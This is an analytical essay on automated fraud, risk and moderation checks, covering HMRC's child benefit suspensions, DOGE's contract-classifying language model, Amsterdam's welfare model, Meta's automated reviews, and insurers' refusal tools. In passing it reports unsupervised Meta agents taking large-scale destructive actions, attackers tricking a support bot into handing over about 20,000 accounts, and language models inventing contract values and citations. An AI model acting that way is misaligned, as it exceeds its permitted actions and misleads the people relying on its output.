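The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), also pays child benefit. It estimates that fraud and error in these payments cost 270 million pounds in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, partly because some families move abroad without reporting it. HMRC decided to look for these families in the Home Office's travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports HMRC's estimate that this will save 366 million pounds gross by 2029–30.

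HMRC's 2024 pilot to reduce Child Benefit fraud went reasonably well. HMRC confirmed that 54% of the claimants it investigated were ineligible and prevented an estimated 15 million pounds in wrong payments. When it began the first full rollout in August 2025, it dropped an early check of payroll tax records, which can show that someone still has a job in Britain. The share of investigated claimants confirmed as ineligible fell to 38%. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* links the missing check to HMRC suspending payments to many more eligible families. HMRC had also made its letters and questionnaires longer and more complicated.

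HMRC's anti-fraud scheme opened 23,794 enquiries and wrongly suspended child benefit for about 13,700 families, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The travel data included flights that people had booked but never taken, and missed some journeys home, such as those of Northern Irish families who flew out of Belfast and came back through Dublin. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that Sharna Vincent's family cancelled a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because of a serious illness, and that HMRC wrote to her about it two years later.

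The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, and the *Guardian* exposed the errors within weeks. HMRC apologised and promised to give families a month to reply before suspending any payment, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. It also agreed to shorten a 70-question form. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors approved of the search for new methods but criticised HMRC's governance and found that staffing problems had contributed to one of the errors.

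Travel records that are right 38% of the time are very useful for choosing which families to ask, especially compared with the worked example on bank screening, where only about 4% of alerts were sound. But they are not accurate enough to justify stopping a family's money before asking. Even the pilot's 54% would have been too low for that, so restoring the payroll check alone would not have been enough. The one-month delay costs HMRC up to a month's extra benefit for each family that really has left, which is small compared with the harm a wrong suspension can do to a household that relies on the payment.

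### A language model and the veterans' contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In March 2025 it announced that it would end 585 contracts, which it expected to free about $900 million. Around then Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool to find more contracts to end. He wrote it in a couple of days and had no experience with health care or government contracts. The tool used a general-purpose language model from OpenAI to classify each contract as "munchable" or not, where "munchable" meant that the department could do without it.

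The news organisation ProPublica obtained the tool's code and published its findings in June 2025. The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model often judged the work from standard clauses and a table of contents. The model had to decide which services VA staff could perform themselves, without any information about what the staff could do. It also made up contract values, putting more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

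The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica confirmed that the department had ended at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said its staff had reviewed every decision, and Lavingia said nobody should act on his code without a review. But some staff reported having only hours to defend a contract. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the cancellations the department would have made without the model. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May after he gave an interview about his work there. Nobody is known to have faced a penalty for the tool itself.

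A current model could process an entire long contract and would probably invent fewer numbers, but it would still need information on whether any VA employee can service a gene-sequencing machine. The human step that the tool was meant to shorten included a phone call to the hospital.

### Amsterdam stops its own trial

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the Dutch tax authority when it developed a model to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to find more errors while bothering fewer people. The developers left out nationality, gender and age and used 15 other factors, such as whether the applicant had received benefits before. They trained a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual factors, asked outside experts to examine it, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

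In early tests, the model wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch citizens, even though it had no data on nationality. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, and the difference largely disappeared. In 2023, the city tried the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications, alongside its normal process. Caseworkers investigated the flagged applications without knowing whether a colleague or the model had chosen them.

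On real applications, the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding real problems, so it failed to do what the city had bought it to do. Amsterdam cancelled the project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros. The city gave its data and code to journalists, who published a detailed account in 2025.

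Amsterdam's trial worked because the city had decided beforehand what would count as success and compared the model with its caseworkers, not with an ideal. Robodebt's pilots gave an equally clear warning, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme was willing to heed it. However, Amsterdam's three months of applications contained few cases from each group, so the second bias may have been partly chance. The city also tested only one model, and a better one might have passed.

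### Automation that reduced errors

American schools give free meals to children from poor families. Parents used to apply on paper, and many made mistakes about their income or never applied. States now match school enrolment lists with the records of families who receive food assistance and sign their children up for free meals automatically. Studies for the US Department of Agriculture have found fewer errors among children enrolled this way than among those whose parents fill in a form. The match relies on information that another agency has already checked, and a wrong match usually results in free meals for a child who may not qualify.

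Since December 2020, Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, has shown many recipients the pay their employer reported for the current period and asked them to confirm or correct it. In the earlier example, the student would see 1,000 dollars in the fortnights when she worked and nothing afterwards, while she still had her payslips. This automates even more of the comparison than Robodebt did, but it catches mistakes before the government overpays anyone.

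### What the failures share and what they leave open

In Australia and Michigan, officials treated a person's silence as evidence against them, and HMRC suspended payments before hearing from families. This appears to save a great deal of money, because the agency no longer has to find people who have moved or help those who don't understand the letter. But the people least able to respond are also the most likely to lose. An automated process that closed the case when nobody replied would instead have left some overpayments uncollected. The default when nobody replies is a policy choice, as is the threshold for a bank alert.

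Australia's budget included the savings expected from Robodebt before the pilots had finished, so an honest evaluation would have left a shortfall. HMRC had evidence from its pilot but then changed the process it had tested. Agencies can avoid these problems by leaving savings out of their budgets until a trial has measured the errors, and by running another trial whenever they remove a check.

These cases cannot show how often automation fails, because parliaments and auditors seldom investigate a system that works, and journalists rarely write about one. If a government runs 500 automated checks and three become scandals, the public will know about those three. The cases also overrepresent wrongful accusations. All the welfare cases involved people whom the agency wrongly accused, and they had every reason to complain. If a tool approves too many false claims, nobody who benefits will report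 it, so that failure could last much longer.

The investigations also provide little evidence about what people would have done instead. Australia's compliance officers looked at evidence before they raised a debt, but nobody reviewed their decisions by the hundreds of thousands, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. Agencies could learn more from trials like Amsterdam's, in which staff and software select from the same applications and investigators don't know which of them chose a case. Such a trial costs little compared with 1.1 billion dollars, and it would also reveal successes that inquiries don't examine.

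## Automation to save money in companies

Companies automate their checks for much the same reason as governments, but public inquiries like the one into Robodebt seldom examine how a private company checks itself. Outsiders usually have to rely on leaked documents, lawsuits and what the company publishes. All three are available for Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its risk reviewers did roughly the same job as the reviewer in the location-map case.

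### From a reviewer's approval to an instant decision

For years, Meta's product teams couldn't send a new feature to users until risk assessors had approved it. The assessors checked whether the feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR, that software would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. The team would then verify for itself that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team would decide when to ask for a human review.

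Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. In the three lines model, Meta was moving work from the second line to the first.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, the *New York Times* reported. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company needed fewer people in some areas now that it had automated more of its reviews.

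*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes the programme as of March 2026. AI fills in documents, looks up legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems. In most cases it does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Protti wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

This version should handle the location map better than a questionnaire would, since a model that scans the proposal might pick out the default audience. It is harder to tell how much the experts add. Meta's *Privacy progress update* puts the workload at about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. "Double-checking" could mean reading all 1,800 or sampling a few dozen, and Protti doesn't specify which.

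### What the regulator's order requires

Meta can't abolish these reviews. In 2019 the US government accused the company, then called Facebook, of misleading users about their privacy, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter supervision. The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, and to record the safeguards and the decision.

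A product that poses a material risk, such as one aimed at minors, also needs a written report that lists each known safeguard the company chose not to use and explains why. If the order had covered the location map, someone would have had to write down why sharing wasn't off by default.

The order also puts designated compliance officers in charge of the programme, and the company can remove them only if a committee of independent directors agrees. An outside assessor examines the programme every two years for 20 years, and must not rely mainly on management's word. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify compliance every quarter and every year. According to an FTC fact sheet, this exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, though he may base the certificate partly on summaries and on certificates from his staff.

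The order's provisions on privacy reviews don't require a person to carry out the reviews. The order also requires the company to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient" methods of controlling risk. Automating the reviews therefore doesn't breach the order by itself, but a review that failed to assess the risks could.

Enforcement has been slow. In 2023 the commission proposed to ban Meta from releasing anything new until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta went to court to stop the commission from reopening the case. The US government was still opposing that attempt in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports Meta's argument that only the court has authority over the settlement. The software that now does the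 reviews has gone through several generations during the dispute.

### "Only low-risk decisions"

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" in an interview reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that people write rules in advance, for instance on deleting data, and the system applies them, while anything it flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

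Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so he and NPR disagree partly about what counts as deciding. People wrote the rules, but the system applies them to each case without a reviewer, so the company has delegated those decisions even if the system contains no AI.

A more practical problem is that someone has to label a project "low-risk" before anyone has examined it closely. The location map looked low-risk on its release form. NPR's documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Those areas surely contain many trivial changes, such as a new colour for a parental-control button. But a company can't know how well it separates trivial changes from the others unless it checks some of the changes it has labelled trivial.

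Meta's audits could provide that check. Suppose software alone clears 90% of 1,800 projects a month, or 1,620, and wrongly clears a serious risk in 1% of them, or about 16. Auditors who examine a random 80 of the 1,620 will find fewer than one of these errors a month on average. Over a year they will find about ten, enough to estimate the error rate roughly, and miss about 185. An audit of this size tests the tool but does little to protect the users of any particular feature. Neither Protti's article nor the statement to NPR gives the size of Meta's audits or the error rate they found.

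### Moderators and language models

Meta has given more figures on content moderation, which checks users' posts against its rules rather than checking Meta's own conduct. The cost motive and the questions about evidence are similar. Meta had long paid outside firms such as Accenture to supply human moderators. In March 2026 it said it would use fewer of them and rely more on advanced AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

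By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Wallace adds that Meta aimed to reach at least 90% in some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) doesn't mention that the target covered only some categories, which makes the plan sound broader. Meta says that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

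Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that break no rule. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

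Meta made some conspicuous errors during the autumn's elections. On 17 October it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity and gave a different explanation the next day. In Brazil, a comment called the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro a future prisoner, and Meta's automatic translation changed this to future president. President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court, which ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Shopkeepers who lose their accounts have no electoral court to help them get the same review.

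### What the 13% leaves out

Meta's test results and its employees' complaints may both be accurate, because a cheaper reviewer can check more posts, and the total number of mistakes can then rise even as the error rate falls. All the figures in this table except the two percentages are invented.

| | Human reviewers | Model, same workload | Model, triple workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts reviewed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
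| Violations found | 50,000 | 55,000 | 165,000 |
| Posts wrongly removed | 10,000 | 8,700 | 26,100 |

The last column applies if the extra posts resemble the first million. Users would then see far more wrongful removals than before, even though the model made fewer mistakes per million posts than the people did.

A tool can also make fewer mistakes overall but more for one group. Suppose human reviewers make 800 mistakes on posts in English and 200 on posts in other languages, while the model makes 560 and 310. The model's total of 870 is 13% lower, but it makes 55% more mistakes on posts in other languages. The employees' accounts suggest an increase of this kind.

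The outside evidence has gaps too. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier rate. But the group can record only the takedowns it hears about, so the increase may simply reflect the group becoming better known. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong.

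To judge Meta's figures, outsiders would need to know how the company chose the test posts, because any model would score well on easy spam. They would also need to know who decided the right answers. If tired contractors or another language model with similar weaknesses did, the score might measure agreement more than accuracy. Outsiders would also need to know how long the human reviewers in the comparison had, because people with ten seconds per post are easier to outperform than people with two minutes.

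Results by language and type of violation would show whether any group had lost out, and the number of posts reviewed would let readers convert the rates into totals. "Mistakes" also needs a definition, because missing a death threat is far worse than removing a holiday photograph, but each can count as one mistake. An independent team should be able to re-check a random sample of posts, including posts the model left up, because nobody appeals against a violation that the system missed. Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how such systems work or how they test them.

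### More code, more incidents

Meta's reviewers were a small part of a larger plan to save labour. In January 2026, Meta's leaders devised Project OT ("Organisation Transformation"), in which AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Hours before Meta cut about 10% of its workforce on 20 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round of cuts. Reuters couldn't establish why (Stan, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, 2026). By then, employees were in open revolt and internal data suggested that the agents weren't delivering the expected gains. Meta confirmed the project and described it as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority areas.

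InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters investigation, cites internal data showing that changes to Meta's code rose by 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing such problems rose by 70%. Unsupervised agents had also begun to take large-scale destructive actions that a person would be unlikely to take.

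If these figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, because there were 3.2 times as many changes and only 1.4 times as many incidents. Incidents per feature stayed about the same. A manager could present the year as a great improvement in safety or as no improvement, depending on which ratio they used. The total number of incidents matters most to users, and it rose by 40%.

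The figures show that automation can increase the amount of work that needs checking. If a company more than triples its code changes and also cuts its reviewers, each remaining reviewer has far more to check, and her software has to cover what she can't. The figures don't show that having fewer risk reviewers led to more incidents, since most of the incidents may have been outages that no privacy reviewer would have prevented.

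### Insurers that save by refusing

Health insurers' tools differ from Meta's because some of their errors directly save the insurer money. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays a private insurer a largely fixed monthly sum for each older or disabled member. If the insurer refuses to pay for a day in a nursing home, it keeps what that day would have cost.

A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It compared each patient with a database of earlier ones. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimates. A case manager who thinks an 85-year-old needs another week has little discretion under such a target, even if she formally makes the recommendation. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning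 and doesn't make coverage decisions.

The families of patients who had lost coverage sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents described clinical staff and doctors as making the decisions.

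Cigna's system, PXDX, is a rule engine that checks the procedure on a doctor's bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that procedure. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, uses no AI and runs only after patients have had their treatment, though a refusal can still leave a patient with the bill.

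In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PXDX go ahead. Neither this ruling nor the one in Minnesota decided whether the refusals were wrong.

### Ninety percent of what?

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of nH Predict's refusals were reversed on appeal. This figure covers only the refusals that were appealed, so it is not the tool's overall error rate, though news reports have sometimes presented it that way. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 20 of 10,000 patients appeal and 18 win, the appeals provide no direct information about the other 9,980. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, or relatives with time to make phone calls. Some win because they send in a document that was missing the first time.

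Across Medicare Advantage in 2023, insurers reversed most of the refusals that were appealed, but less than a tenth of all refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million full or partial refusals of advance approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about 306,000. The true share of wrong refusals could be well above a tenth, because many people with good cases never appeal.

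A random sample avoids this problem. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 requests for advance approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of June 2019. In 2022 the office estimated that 13% of such requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That estimate covers decisions by people and software together, so it can't serve as an error rate for nH Predict. But the same method could produce one if a court or regulator required UnitedHealth to hand over a random sample of its files, and the review would probably cost less than a month of the litigation.

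### Deloitte's assurance review

In the Australian case, the cost-cutting was in the review itself. After Robodebt, the government paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review another automated system, which penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte was to check whether the system's rules and software matched the law. The department published the report in mid-2025.

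Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in one of the court cases that had ended Robodebt's income averaging. A corrected version published that October disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, and listed 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

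The department said that the corrections left the report's findings and recommendations unchanged. That may well be true, since the review had identified real defects in the system despite the invented footnotes. But the government had paid for assurance, and a reader who finds one false quotation has reason to doubt that anyone checked the rest. GPT-4o was an old model by then, and a current one with access to a library would probably invent fewer sources.

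The mistake came to light within months because the report was public and Rudge knew the literature. If Deloitte had written the same report for a bank's audit committee, only a few directors would have read it, and they would have had less reason to check the footnotes.

### Why the savings come first

A company that cuts its reviewers sees the saving in that year's accounts, but the harm from a case they would have caught may take years to appear. Much of that harm also falls on people outside the company. The two effects combine in the example of the invented social media company, which cut its review team from 12 people to one.

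Suppose a company replaces 11 reviewers, who each cost $200,000 a year, with a tool that costs $500,000 a year. It saves $1.7 million a year, but without the reviewers it releases two more harmful features each year, and each does $3 million of damage to users. The users recover a third of that through lawsuits four years later.

The cut saves the company $1.7 million but does $6 million of damage, so society loses overall. The company still gains, because it will pay only $2 million for each year's mistakes, and will pay it four years later. At an interest rate of 10%, that $2 million is worth only about $1.4 million today, which leaves the company roughly $300,000 ahead. Users bear the other $4 million of damage. The executive who made the cut does better still if she receives a bonus this year and changes jobs before the lawsuits start.

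A company can underestimate what it loses by automating reviewers' jobs even if everyone involved is honest. The finance department can count salaries exactly, but it can only guess how many harmful features the reviewers would have stopped, and the people best placed to make that guess have just lost their jobs. Directors' legal duty to oversee the company seldom corrects this, because directors face penalties more for bad faith than for poor estimates.

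A privacy failure can become expensive long after the decisions that led to it, as a case against Meta shows. A New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over false statements about data privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case concerned what Meta told the public, not how it reviewed its products.

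Errors become visible sooner when the victim knows about them and has some influence. Users could view the No Kings account again after about 90 minutes, although its administrators couldn't get into it for several hours. Hutchinson describes a breach in which attackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, whose owners would soon have noticed. A teenager whose location is visible to a stranger may never notice. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to cut spending on preventing misses, which is the main purpose of a review before launch.

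Refused insurance claims only partly fit this pattern. The patient learns of the refusal at once, but may not know that it is wrong or have the strength to fight it. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal against a PXDX refusal. An insurer that expects so few appeals can expect to save money on most of its wrong refusals.

### The reply from the record of manual review

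Defenders of automation can point out that the reviewers it replaces weren't very good either. Meta's outside assessor examined the privacy programme for the six months to April 2021, when people still did almost all the reviews. The assessor found that the foundations were in place, but that gaps and weaknesses required substantial additional work. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* concluded that these gaps posed substantial risks to the public. The public version omits most of the details, so readers can't tell from it how many risky features the reviewers missed.

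The same document describes a failure that software might have caught. Meta promised parents that children on its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved, but from June 2018 to July 2019 a coding error let some children join group chats with unapproved people. A reviewer who read only the design would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the code. Protti's tools also scan the code, and a program could test every possible route into a group chat before each release.

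Manual moderation also harms people. Meta outsourced much of the work to poorly paid people in Kenya and elsewhere, who spent their days looking at violence and abuse. Heer quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who observes that critics object both when people do this work and when machines do it. The advocacy group EPIC is among the critics of automated risk assessment. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, call Meta's turn to AI another example of a large technology company putting profit first. They may be right about the motive, but a company can save money and improve its checks at the same time, as the free school meals programme did.

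Cheaper checks can also allow a company to do more of them. If a review by a person costs $1,000, a company with an annual budget of $2 million can afford 2,000. If software does an adequate first review for $10, the company could check 20,000 changes for $200,000 and spend the remaining $1.8 million on 1,800 thorough reviews by people. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need more AI, but also checks by people. Protti says that Meta now also monitors products after launch.

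That argument depends on what the company does with the savings. In the example, the human reviewers keep nine-tenths of the budget. Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation and hasn't published the figures that would show whether its remaining experts now spend more time on difficult cases.

More checks also help only the people they protect. Cigna had generally paid for one nerve test before adding it to PXDX, because having a doctor review each bill would have cost too much. ProPublica found that Cigna expected the change to add more than 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.
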